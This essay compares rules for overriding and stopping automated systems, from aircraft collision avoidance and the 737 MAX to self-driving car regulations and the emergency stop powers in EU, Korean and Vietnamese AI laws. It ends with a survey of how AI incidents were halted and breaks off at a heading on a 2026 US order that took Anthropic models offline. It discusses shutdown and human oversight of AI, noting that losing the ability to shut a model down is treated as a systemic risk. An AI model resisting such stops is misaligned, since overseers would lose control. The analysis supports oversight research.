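An aircraft can't stop in the air the way an exchange can halt trading to give everyone time to reconsider. If a collision warning system issues an instruction to climb while a controller tells the crew to descend, the crew needs a rule for which instruction to follow. International aviation rules now give priority to the system's instruction in that situation. Road traffic law started from the opposite principle, that a driver must always be able to take control, but has since added exceptions.

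### How TCAS coordinates two crews

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is an onboard aircraft computer that works independently of controllers on the ground. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio. They reply with their altitude, and TCAS uses the time each reply takes to calculate how far away the aircraft is. If another aircraft may become a threat, TCAS issues a traffic advisory, a spoken "traffic, traffic". The crew should then look for the other aircraft, but should not manoeuvre because of the advisory. If a collision looks likely, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, which instructs the crew to climb or descend, or to limit a climb or descent.

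When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two computers exchange messages so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". If both computers choose the same direction, the one with the higher identification number reverses its choice. Neither crew hears the other's instruction.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the United Nations agency for aviation standards. According to ICAO's *RSA11 TCAS*, resolution advisories usually come 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft are closest. ICAO's training standard gives pilots 5 seconds to begin responding. A first instruction to climb or descend typically calls for 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second, so with the shortest usual warning a crew can move at most:

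**(15 s − 5 s) × 25 ft/s = 250 ft**

With 35 seconds' warning, the figure is 750 feet. The distance between the aircraft grows twice as fast if both crews respond correctly, but a crew that goes the wrong way at the same rate cancels the other crew's gain.

### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002 a Tupolev 154 flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft near Überlingen in southern Germany. All 69 people on the Tupolev and both Boeing pilots died. The aircraft had been flying at 36,000 feet on crossing paths, and one controller in Zurich was handling both. Germany's accident investigation bureau (BFU) reconstructed the last minute in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), using the flight recorders, radio recordings and the memory of the Tupolev's collision avoidance computer (TCAS), which had also stored the Boeing's advisories.

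| Time (UTC) | Seconds left | Boeing 757 | Tupolev 154 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | 50 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory |
| 21:34:49 | 43 | Flying level | Controller starts telling the crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 21:34:56 | 36 | TCAS instruction: "descend, descend" | Pilot pushes the nose down; TCAS instruction: "climb, climb" |
| 21:34:58 | 34 | Captain has switched off the autopilot and begins to descend | Still descending |
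| 21:34:59 | 33 | Descending | Copilot reports the instruction to climb; the captain replies that the controller is guiding them down |
| 21:35:02 | 30 | Descending | Pilot pulls back, and the descent stops getting steeper |
| 21:35:03 | 29 | Descending | Controller repeats the order, and the captain acknowledges it |
| 21:35:05 | 27 | Descending | Pilot pushes the nose down again |
| 21:35:10 | 22 | TCAS instruction: "increase descent" | Descending |
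| 21:35:19 | 13 | Crew report a "TCAS descent" to Zurich | Descending |
| 21:35:24 | 8 | Descending | TCAS instruction: "increase climb"; copilot points it out again |
| 21:35:32 | 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's captain was an instructor in the right-hand seat, supervising the pilot who was flying. The copilot who twice pointed out the TCAS instruction, which was correct, sat behind them and had no official function on that flight, so he had no authority to act on it. The controller also told the crew that the other aircraft was ahead to their right, when it was to their left.

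The crews would probably have avoided the collision if both had followed TCAS or both had followed the controller. The Boeing descended about 1,100 feet, so it would have passed about that far below the Tupolev if the Tupolev had stayed level, and farther below if the Tupolev had climbed. If the Boeing crew had ignored TCAS and stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below them.

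The investigators named two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev crew kept descending after TCAS had advised them to climb. They also blamed the Swiss air navigation company, which for years had tolerated one controller working alone on quiet nights while the other rested. Maintenance that night had disabled the main telephone lines, and controllers in Karlsruhe who saw the danger on their radar could not reach Zurich.

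The rules in force in 2002 did not make clear whether the Tupolev's captain should follow TCAS or the controller. One ICAO document warned pilots against manoeuvring in the opposite direction to an advisory. Another let them exercise their "best judgement and full authority" in resolving a conflict. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control, but also told pilots to follow its advisories. The Tupolev's operations manual described looking out of the window and carrying out controllers' instructions as the most important protection against collision. The BFU listed these incomplete and partly contradictory rules among the causes of the accident.

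### Putting the advisory above the controller

ICAO later removed the ambiguity. The controllers' guide *ACAS* (ICAO's general term for systems like TCAS) summarises the current procedure. Pilots must respond to a resolution advisory immediately and follow it even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advisory.

Europe has put these duties into law. The version that Britain's Civil Aviation Authority publishes, *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, allows a crew to disregard an advisory only if following it would jeopardise the aircraft. Crews must also keep the system in a mode that can issue advisories, except in specified cases such as permitted equipment faults and abnormal procedures.

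A resolution advisory takes priority over the controller's instructions, but *ACAS Bulletin 22* explains that a crew must obey the controller until one arrives. The bulletin discusses pilots who changed course against instructions after receiving only a traffic advisory or seeing another aircraft on the display. Under this rule, the Tupolev crew were right to obey the controller when he began speaking, 43 seconds before the collision, but they would have had to change direction when the resolution advisory arrived seven seconds later.

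One reason to follow the collision warning system rather than the controller is that the controller's radar updates more slowly and less accurately, according to safety advice reported by FlightGlobal. Under the same advice, pilots should not reject an advisory just because they can see traffic outside, since they may be looking at the wrong aircraft. Spoken orders also take time, and the Zurich controller's first order lasted almost eight seconds. The advisories had arrived by the time he finished.

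Under the procedures, once a crew leaves its assigned path to follow an advisory, the controller is no longer responsible for keeping it apart from the other aircraft affected. The controller becomes responsible again on acknowledging the crew's report that it is returning to that path. This temporary transfer is clear, but the controller may not know it has happened until a pilot reports it. At Überlingen, the Boeing crew's report came only 13 seconds before the collision, after the controller had twice ordered the Tupolev to descend.

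Some crews have not complied despite a clear rule. Learmount reports a near miss in which a Boeing 767 crew ignored an advisory to descend and instead climbed, as the controller had told them to. An Airbus A319 crew was following its own advisory to climb, and the aircraft missed each other by 400 feet vertically and half a kilometre horizontally. The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, warned in *SIB 2013-11R1* that crews might read some manuals as permission to disregard an advisory when they thought they could see there was no danger.

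### The pilot in command

TCAS instructions take priority over the controller's, but under a US regulation, 14 CFR 91.3, the pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft and has final authority over its operation. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may break the general flight rules as far as needed to deal with it. The FAA can ask for a written report afterwards.

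A separate regulation covers departures from a controller's clearance, which is permission to fly a particular route or altitude. eCFR's *§ 91.123 Compliance with ATC clearances and instructions* allows a pilot to depart from a clearance in an emergency or in response to a TCAS resolution advisory, but the pilot must tell the controller as soon as possible. The FAA had allowed departures for resolution advisories since the first trials of TCAS, and made this a formal rule in its *Notification to Air Traffic Control (ATC) of Deviations From ATC Clearances* (1995).

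The American regulation permits pilots to follow an advisory and the European one requires it, but the difference is smaller in practice. FAA guidance from 2001, which the BFU quotes, told pilots to respond to an advisory at once unless that would endanger the flight or they could definitely see the aircraft that caused it. A crew that did not respond "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe operation". A captain can still refuse an advisory, but will need a safety reason and may have to explain it to investigators.

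On most aircraft, the pilot carries out the collision-avoidance manoeuvre. Some Airbus models have an autopilot that can fly it, but the pilot can disconnect the autopilot.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing gave software more direct control of the 737 MAX, with weaker safeguards. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was flying at too steep an angle to the oncoming air. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If a pilot raised the nose with the switches on the control column, MCAS could activate again five seconds after the pilot released them. Boeing did not describe the system in the pilots' manual.

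On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with an angle-of-attack sensor reading about 20 degrees too high. MCAS, an automated flight control function, repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the captain countered it more than twenty times. He then handed control to the first officer, who could not hold the nose up. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

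A different crew had met the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. They used two switches to cut power to the motor that moves the tail, and reached their destination. The captain on the second flight had the same switches and legal authority, but he didn't know that MCAS existed and didn't recognise that the situation called for using them.

Boeing then told airlines about the system, but this did not prevent a second crash. On 10 March 2019 another false sensor reading activated MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The crew cut the power to the tail motor, but at high speed they could not move the tail back by hand. Power to the motor was back on when MCAS pushed the nose down for the last time, and the crash killed all 157 people aboard. The crew knew how to disable the system, but doing so left the aircraft in a dangerous condition from which they could not recover in time.

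These crashes are the main case against giving machines priority. The pilots had final legal authority, but MCAS acted on bad sensor data and kept activating despite their attempts to correct it. The FAA required a redesign before lifting the grounding order. MCAS now compares both sensors, activates only once for each high reading, and is limited so that pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column.

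The case for giving TCAS priority is stronger because crews hear its instructions, train to follow them and can refuse them. A false altitude from a transponder could still produce a harmful advisory, so the exception for advisories that would endanger the aircraft matters. However, a crew with half a minute or less will rarely be able to prove that the computer is mistaken.

### The Vienna Convention and the driver's off switch

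For cars, lawmakers first had to decide whether a machine could drive at all. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, as Chesterman (2019) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy*. The driver must be able to control the vehicle at all times. Some European governments worried that this ruled out automated driving.

An amendment that took effect in 2016 accepts systems that influence how a vehicle drives if the driver can override them or switch them off, or if they comply with international technical rules for vehicles. A system that complies with those rules needs an override only if the rules require one. A further amendment, in force since July 2022, treats the requirement for a driver as satisfied when an automated driving system complies with the technical rules and the law of the country where it is operating.

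Smith (2016), in *Controlling Humans and Machines*, finds it striking that the treaty's first amendment recognises a driver's authority to disable systems that may be there for safety. He writes mainly about weapons and uses cars to illustrate a wider bias towards human discretion. Most cars have no speed limiter and no lock that stops a drunk driver from starting the engine, though he argues that either could substantially improve road safety and would rarely cause a tragedy if it failed.

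His argument is strongest for devices that only prevent a dangerous action. A speed limiter that fails may occasionally stop a driver from accelerating out of danger, but it cannot steer the car into a wall. MCAS could create danger by itself, so it needed a reliable override much more than a speed limiter does.

### Ten seconds to take over

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets technical rules of the kind the Vienna amendment refers to. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake for long periods without input from the driver. The first version, in force from January 2021, allowed these systems at up to 60 km/h. Since January 2023 the limit has been 130 km/h, and the systems may change lanes. They may operate only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic.

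Only a deliberate action by the driver can start the system. She must be in her seat with her belt fastened, the car must detect that she is available to take over, and a recorder must be working. The recorder stores the interactions between driver and system so that investigators can establish which was in control.

If the system meets a situation it cannot handle, such as missing lane markings or bad weather, it issues a transition demand, a request for the driver to take over. It must give a visual signal and a sound or vibration, switch off any entertainment on the car's displays, and strengthen the warning within 4 seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, the system keeps driving for at least 10 seconds before it begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, which stops the car with its hazard lights on. After a severe failure, it may begin the manoeuvre at once.

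At 130 km/h, a car travels 36.1 metres per second. Suppose that it keeps that speed for the 10 seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s², the strongest braking the system should normally aim for in this manoeuvre:

**10 s × 36.1 m/s + (36.1 m/s)² ÷ (2 × 4 m/s²) ≈ 361 m + 163 m = 524 m**

The car stops about 19 seconds after the demand, more than half a kilometre further on. The system therefore has to detect trouble early, or slow down before the driver responds. If the driver falls asleep, the process takes longer, because the car may take 30 seconds to determine that she is unavailable and may then warn her for another 15 before issuing the demand. From 130 km/h, the car could take a little over a minute to stop after she falls asleep.

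If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the automated system must keep control and carry out a minimum risk manoeuvre. Whether this brings the car to a safe state depends on where it stops. The system must aim for the safest place available, such as the hard shoulder, and a system approved for speeds above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes to get there. A slower system may have to stop in its own lane, where other drivers could hit the car. After the stop, the car cannot move off without manual input, and the driver must restart the engine before using the system again.

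### When the driver's intervention causes the danger

UN Regulation 157 states in its introduction that the driver can override the system "at any time", but its binding clauses qualify this. Turning the wheel overrides the system only if the driver uses enough force for long enough, and the threshold depends on whether the driver seems attentive. During an emergency manoeuvre, the system may delay switching off until the risk of a collision has passed. It may also reduce or suppress the driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision.

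These clauses guard against a driver who looks up, panics and steers into another car. In October 2018, a test driver for the self-driving car company Waymo took over in Mountain View, California, when another car moved into his lane. He changed lanes and hit a motorcyclist. Waymo said its simulation showed that the software would have avoided the crash. Although Waymo was assessing its own product, the crash illustrates how an override can cause harm.

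A human driver may intervene too late to prevent harm. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Chesterman recounts that the car's software determined 1.3 seconds before impact that emergency braking was necessary. Uber had disabled that function to avoid erratic driving, and relied on a safety driver whom the system was not designed to alert. The driver, who according to the police had probably been watching a television programme, braked about a second after the collision.

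At 40 miles per hour, the car was about 23 metres away when the software identified the danger, roughly its stopping distance on a dry road. Automatic braking would at least have made the impact much slower. A person who learned of the danger only then would hardly have had time to move her foot. Prosecutors later charged the safety driver and not Uber, although people who are not actively driving seldom stay attentive enough to be a reliable backup. For this reason, several manufacturers planned to avoid systems that let drivers look away but expect them to take over again on request.

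Regulation 157 makes the driver's task easier by giving her a warning and a stop that does not depend on her. But if the sensors report an obstacle that isn't there, the same clauses could briefly keep an alert driver from correcting the car. The regulation limits this risk by allowing the delay and the suppression only when a collision is imminent, and inspectors examine the system's safety design before approval. These safeguards do not eliminate the risk, but manufacturers may choose not to use either power.

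### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 moves much of the responsibility for a vehicle's driving from the driver to a company. Approval under Regulation 157 does not itself assign this responsibility. Under the Act, the Secretary of State may authorise a vehicle as self-driving if it can travel safely and legally without a person controlling or monitoring it. Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", normally its manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how it drives.

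The person in the driving seat becomes the "user-in-charge". While the system is driving, she cannot be guilty of offences that arise from the way the car drives, such as speeding or running a red light. She remains responsible for matters such as insurance and the condition of the vehicle. After a transition demand, her immunity lasts until she takes control or the time allowed for the handover runs out. For journeys without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator is responsible for overseeing the vehicle.

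This allocation addresses the unfairness of blaming a supervisor who had no real chance to intervene. It also makes the length of the transition period legally important, because a driver who misses the deadline can become liable again while the car is still bringing itself to a stop. The Secretary of State can suspend or withdraw an authorisation and impose sanctions on the company.

Most of this scheme was not yet operating in 2026. In May the government brought into force the part of the Act on permits for automated passenger services (Digital Policy Alert, *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026*) and launched a pilot programme (Future Transport News, *UK launches consultation on safety principles for self-driving vehicles*). These steps allow services resembling taxis and buses, but do not release the owner of a private car from responsibility.

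Authorisation depends on a statement of safety principles that Parliament has not yet approved. Lightwood (2026), in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, told Parliament on 17 June that the government would submit the statement in 2027. The draft would require automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Consultation on the draft closed on 9 September.

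An older law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, lets the Secretary of State list vehicles as automated for insurance purposes. Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026) found that the list was still empty on 19 June. A British motorist who uses a lane keeping system is therefore still legally the driver, even while the car is steering.

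## Stop powers in AI statutes: the European Union, Korea and Vietnam

The European Union, Korea and Vietnam all have binding provisions on halting an AI system while it is running, but none sets a deadline for the halt in minutes or hours. These provisions are much vaguer than the rules for aircraft and cars. Regulators wrote those rules for one kind of machine at a time, so they could set limits in feet and seconds, whereas a general AI statute has to cover software that ranks job applicants, reads medical scans or controls a water supply.

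### How the EU divides the authority

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, reserves its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because they are used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring, policing or ranking emergency calls. Others are high-risk because they belong to a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a machine or a medical device. The Act calls the company that markets a system its provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer.

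The provider must supply the means of stopping a high-risk system. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and override a particular result. They must also be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". Each ability is required only "as appropriate and proportionate". The provider can build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

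The Act doesn't define a safe state. For software that ranks emergency calls, a blank screen is safe only if the dispatchers can still rank calls by hand. Perez notes that the Act mentions backup plans as one way a provider may make a system robust but doesn't require them.

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must assign oversight of the system to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It is otherwise free to organise its staff, and the article doesn't expressly require an overseer to be on duty whenever the system runs. EU law is stricter about trading algorithms, where a firm's compliance staff must always be able to reach someone with access to the kill function.

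The deployer must also suspend use of the system if it has reason to think that the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions. It must inform the provider or distributor and the national authority "without undue delay". Perez objects that the provider writes those instructions, and that the deployer gets no independent way to find the remaining risks. A suspension also covers only one deployer, so if one of twenty hospitals using the same system suspends it, the other nineteen can carry on until they, the provider or an authority act.

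A provider that has reason to consider its system in breach of the Act must "immediately" correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. But a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, replaces the original company as the provider. The original company, which may still run the underlying model, must then give the new provider information and "reasonably expected technical access". Perez points out that these duties serve the approval process, not emergencies, so the duty to stop the system can fall on the company less able to stop it.

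### What public authorities can order

Each member state has a market surveillance authority, which checks products on sale. The European Commission's *Article 79* sets out the procedure this authority follows for AI systems. If the authority has sufficient reason to consider a system a risk, it first evaluates whether the system complies with the Act. If the system does not comply, the authority orders the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall it by a deadline of at most 15 working days. The authority may itself restrict, prohibit, withdraw or recall the system only if the company fails to do enough. The authority's measure counts as justified unless another member state or the Commission objects within three months, or within 30 days if the system breaks one of the Act's bans.

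Article 82 of the EU AI Act lets an authority require measures against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous. Article 83 covers faulty paperwork, such as a missing safety marking, registration or technical file. If the provider doesn't fix the problem, the authority can take the system off the market, even if it has harmed nobody.

Most of these measures control whether a company may sell or supply a system. Recall goes further, because the Act's definition includes taking a system out of service or disabling its use. The authority can therefore use a recall order, backed by a procedure, to end the operation of a system that customers already have, but it has no direct control of the machine. Only the overseers whom the deployer has assigned may use the built-in stop, so officials can use it only if their own organisation is the deployer, as when a police force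 runs the system.

The Commission has a separate power over general-purpose models, the large models on which other companies build their products. Under Article 93, it can request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that ignores the request faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the request works much like an order. Companies can also sign a voluntary code of practice, in which they promise to restrict or withdraw a model if they themselves judge its systemic risks unacceptable. Those risks include people losing the ability to shut the model down.

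The Act links the overseer, deployer, provider and authority mainly through duties to notify one another. Perez found no duty on any of them to confirm that a system has stopped, and no rule on who may allow it to restart. The EU's trading rules are better on restarts because they require a designated member of staff to turn a repeating strategy back on.

Most of the duties on companies don't apply yet. Amendments in 2026 postponed Articles 14 and 26 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* and *Article 26*. The amendments did not postpone the national authorities' powers in the same way, and these have applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*. For at least 16 months, an authority can therefore evaluate a dangerous system but cannot fault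 its provider under the Act for leaving out the stop function. It can still enforce the parts of the Act already in force, such as the bans on certain practices.

### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) adds a safeguard for remote biometric identification, typically picking a person out of a crowd by comparing faces with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If the second reviewer is ill or disagrees, nobody may act on the match. The system keeps running, but the rule restricts what people do with its result.

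The word "separately" matters. Suppose that each reviewer wrongly confirms one false match in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm the same false match with a probability of:

**0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or one in a hundred**

If the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and always agrees, the rate stays at one in ten. Even when the reviewers work separately, the true rate is probably between one in ten and the rate expected if their judgments were independent, because both see the same pair of similar faces and know that the computer has proposed a match.

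The requirement for two reviewers does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A police force may therefore need only one reviewer where a stadium or shop needs two. The argument for the exception is that a second check takes time, and an officer may have only a moment before a suspect leaves a station. But a false match does the most damage in these fields, where it can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

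The police face a different check when they search recorded footage for a suspect. Under Article 26(10), they must request authorisation, in advance or within 48 hours, from a judge or from an administrative authority whose decision a court can review. They don't need it for the first identification of a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. If the judge or authority refuses, the police must immediately stop using the system for that search and delete the personal data connected with it. Someone outside the police can therefore withdraw authority for a search that has already begun, although the police may have had the results for two days before they ask.

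### Korea's emergency shutdown

Article 60 of Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization has provided for an "emergency shutdown" since 2020 (Korea Legislation Research Institute [KLRI], 2020). The head of any central government agency may request one from anyone who develops technology covered by the Act, uses it or provides a service with it, if a shutdown is necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless there is good cause to refuse, but the article doesn't define good cause.

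In law, this power is stronger than an EU authority's because the agency can use it without an evaluation, a finding that a company broke a rule, or harm that has already happened. It is also narrower because it covers only harm to life or body, which excludes losing one's savings to a faulty system.

Article 60 also lets the Minister of Science and ICT include a shutdown function among the minimum safety measures for such technology, but the minister can only recommend that companies adopt these measures. An agency could therefore lawfully request a shutdown from a company that has no quick way to carry it out. Perez adds that the power to request a shutdown is spread across the whole central government, with no institution dedicated to it, and finds it hard to see how it would work in an emergency.

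Korea's newer Framework Act on AI, in force since January 2026, does not close this gap. Companies must manage risks throughout a system's life, and providers of "high-impact" AI must assign people to oversee it. If an investigation finds a breach, the Minister can order the company to end it. The new act refers to the older law's emergency shutdown once, in a provision that funds research into how to implement it, which suggests the government knows the function needs more work.

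### Vietnam's rule for serious incidents

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence took effect on 1 March 2026. Under Article 12, in the government's unofficial English translation, developers and providers must promptly fix, temporarily suspend or recall the system after a serious incident, and notify the competent authority. Deployers and users must record the incident, report it promptly and help resolve it. State agencies verify the report, guide the response and can require suspension, recall or reassessment "when necessary".

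Perez considers this the most complete division of responsibility in any national law he examined. Unlike an EU authority, which must normally give the company a chance to fix the problem first, a Vietnamese agency can step in without doing so. However, Article 12 applies only after a serious incident has occurred, so an agency that expects one would have to rely on another provision.

Under Article 35, systems already in operation on 1 March 2026 have 12 months to comply with the law, or 18 months in healthcare, education and finance. During that time, the authority can request that such a system be suspended or shut down if it determines that the system poses a risk of serious harm. The two articles let officials stop newer systems only after an incident.

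### A failure at 02:00

A hypothetical case shows how the three laws would work. At 02:00 on a Tuesday, an AI system that ranks emergency calls for an ambulance service begins placing cardiac arrests near the bottom of the queue. Each patient needs help within a few minutes. The example assumes that the EU's postponed duties already apply and that the event counts as a serious incident in the EU and Vietnam.

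| | European Union | Korea | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ambulance service** | Its overseer can stop the system at once. The service must suspend use "without undue delay" | Must shut down on request, absent good cause | Must record and promptly report the incident, and help to fix it |
| **Provider** | Must act "immediately" if it has reason to think the system breaches the Act | Must shut down on request, absent good cause | Must "promptly" fix, suspend or recall the system |
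| **Public authority** | Must take appropriate measures within seven days of the provider's report | Any agency head can request a shutdown at once | Can require a suspension when necessary |

Under the EU AI Act, the overseer can override a single ranking to protect the next patient, or stop the system to protect later patients. The service must also inform the provider immediately, and then the authority. If the service cannot reach the provider, it takes over the duty to report the incident. The Act has no equivalent rule on who takes over the power to stop the system if the overseer is absent.

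Official action is much slower. If a patient has died, the provider has up to ten days to report the incident. The authority must then take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report, according to Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IX*, a law firm's copy of that part of the Act. If both use all the time they have:

**10 days + 7 days = 17 days**

These are outer limits, and an authority that has heard from the ambulance service can start sooner. But even a quick official response would take hours, which is too slow for patients who have only minutes.

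In Korea, an agency head could lawfully request a shutdown at 02:05 because lives are in imminent danger. Someone would first have to work out which agency to call, reach a person entitled to speak for its head, and find someone at the company who could carry out the request. Under Vietnam's law, the main duty falls on the provider, whose staff may be asleep, and the ambulance service is expected to report the incident but not required to stop the system. Article 12 does not prevent the dispatchers from ignoring the rankings on their own initiative, which is probably what would save the next caller in all three countries.

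### Can people do what the law asks of them?

The overseer in the control room can act in time only if she notices that the rankings are wrong. Htin argues in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that laws such as the AI Act require a person to be present but don't ensure that the person is capable of oversight. People's attention fades when they passively monitor any reliable machine. Htin's example is Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, which crashed in Indonesia in 2021. The automatic throttle malfunctioned, and the pilots did not check the engine instruments for several minutes. By the time the autopilot disconnected, they could no longer recover.

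Htin also cites a 2016 experiment on automation bias, in which participants in a simulated fire followed a robot guide instead of taking a clearly marked safe route, although the robot had malfunctioned earlier. The AI Act requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of this tendency, but an overseer who is aware of it may still be unable to resist it. A harder problem arises when a hospital buys a system because it detects tumours that doctors cannot see, since a doctor who has to verify such a result cannot do so by looking for the tumour herself.

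Htin concludes that a regulator who requires a task people cannot reliably perform in effect requires a breach of duty. The operator then tends to be blamed, as the safety driver was in the Uber case.

The best reply is that Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them *effectively*. If the ambulance system fails in a way that no dispatcher could notice in time, its provider has arguably breached that requirement, however attentive the dispatcher was. Htin favours the same shift of responsibility, but through negligence law. Deployers would have to train staff on failures as well as normal use, and to slow some decisions, for example by having a judge write down her reasons before she sees a computer's risk score. Developers would have to show that people can supervise their product. Courts would presume negligence if a harm was unexplained and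 the developer could not show that it had followed a recognised standard.

This reply is persuasive, but it depends on how strictly authorities interpret "effectively", for which the Act sets no test. One reasonable test would be to insert errors into the system during a night shift and time how long the overseers take to notice them and stop the system. If they took longer than the intervention window, the provider would have to slow the system, add an automatic stop or keep the system out of that use.

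### Forty instruments, seven binding stops

Perez surveyed forty instruments for governing AI, including statutes, international agreements, technical standards and company policies. Only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping, and only three of those, the EU's AI Act, Korea's informatization act and Vietnam's law, are aimed at a system in operation. None fully answers his four questions about a stop.

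The other four binding instruments mostly apply to a service or its use. In China, a generative AI provider that discovers illegal content must stop producing and transmitting it, and regulators can suspend the service in serious cases. Newer Chinese rules on human-like chatbots require a provider that finds a major security threat to limit or stop the service and keep the records. Korea's AI framework act is included because an order to end a violation may force a company to stop offering its system. In California, a provider must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of discovering that the customer has altered the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated.

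The count of seven in forty somewhat understates the law's coverage. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots that address much the same problem, and without them the count would be seven in twenty-seven. The forty also include voluntary standards and company policies, which cannot impose a binding legal duty. Even so, the survey includes the main AI statutes then in force, and it supports the narrower point that very few of them provide for stopping a running system.

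Perez also examines whether the laws cover each place where someone could halt an AI agent: the model, the agent's connections to outside tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors and the power supply. Different companies often control these places, and stopping one may leave the others working. No law in the survey provides for a halt at several of them at once, and none in force covers the processors or the power supply.

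### What stopped AI systems in 1,400 incidents

Perez also examined what happened when AI systems caused harm, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue maintained by a non-profit organisation, which held 1,480 incidents from 2003 to 2026. He used 80 to develop his coding rules. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then coded the other 1,400 independently. For each incident, both models read the same summary and up to eight reports, then recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez resolved some disagreements himself and settled the rest by rules he had registered in advance, though he had already reviewed the disagreements in a preview of 200 incidents.

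He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental. In 972 of the remaining 1,213, or 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system. Of the 241 stops, 76 were decisions by companies, 58 were orders from government agencies, 41 came from courts and 34 came from platforms or cloud providers. Only 32 were built-in technical stops, the closest thing to a kill switch.

The coding classified none of the 1,213 incidents as impossible in principle to stop. In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, someone could have stopped the system but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but legal authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126. Perez's example of missing authority is COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending. Critics documented its errors and racial bias, but neither the courts that heard challenges nor any other body halted it.

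The pattern reversed for machines that act in the physical world or with little supervision. Technology was the missing element in 51 of 64 cases of physical harm and in 30 of 35 cases involving autonomous systems. Perez did not plan this comparison in advance and describes it as exploratory.

The results have two weaknesses. The database collects harms that became public, so it is less likely to include a system that someone quietly stopped before it hurt anyone. The definition of a stop is hard to apply. Perez counts Uber's suspension of its test programme after the death of Elaine Herzberg as a stop. He does not count a Californian shopping mall's withdrawal of its security robots within days of one running into a child, because the harm was already complete. The two cases look similar, and other researchers might have coded them the same way.

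Language models made it possible to code every incident, but agreement between them is only limited evidence that the coding is accurate. They agreed on what stopped the system in 80 per cent of cases, and on whether a stop was feasible in 60 per cent. Corrected for chance, the second figure is 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what guessing would produce. The models can also agree because they make the same mistake. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which they had agreed and changed the coding of five.

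The finding that legal authority is usually what is missing is the most fragile. Perez's rules told the models to treat harm from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap, on the grounds that what victims mainly lack is a duty on someone to remove it. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases. If those cases counted as technical instead, because platforms cannot reliably screen such content beforehand, the legal share would fall from 80 per cent to:

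**(506 − 249) ÷ 632 ≈ 41 per cent**

The reversal for autonomous systems doesn't depend much on deepfakes, but it comes from only 35 incidents. If it holds for AI agents, a new power to order a shutdown would often achieve little by itself, because nobody would have a working way to carry out the order. A duty to build a stop into the system would matter more. Of the three laws aimed at systems already in operation, only the EU's makes this duty binding, and it does so only for high-risk systems, so an agent that pays a company's bills would probably fall outside it.

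## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

No US federal law specifically authorizes the government to stop a running AI system. In June 2026, the Commerce Department halted two using export controls, the rules on which goods and technology Americans may send or disclose to foreigners. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter restricting foreigners' access to its newest models, and the company withdrew them from everyone for more than two weeks.

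### From release to shutdown, 9 to 12 June

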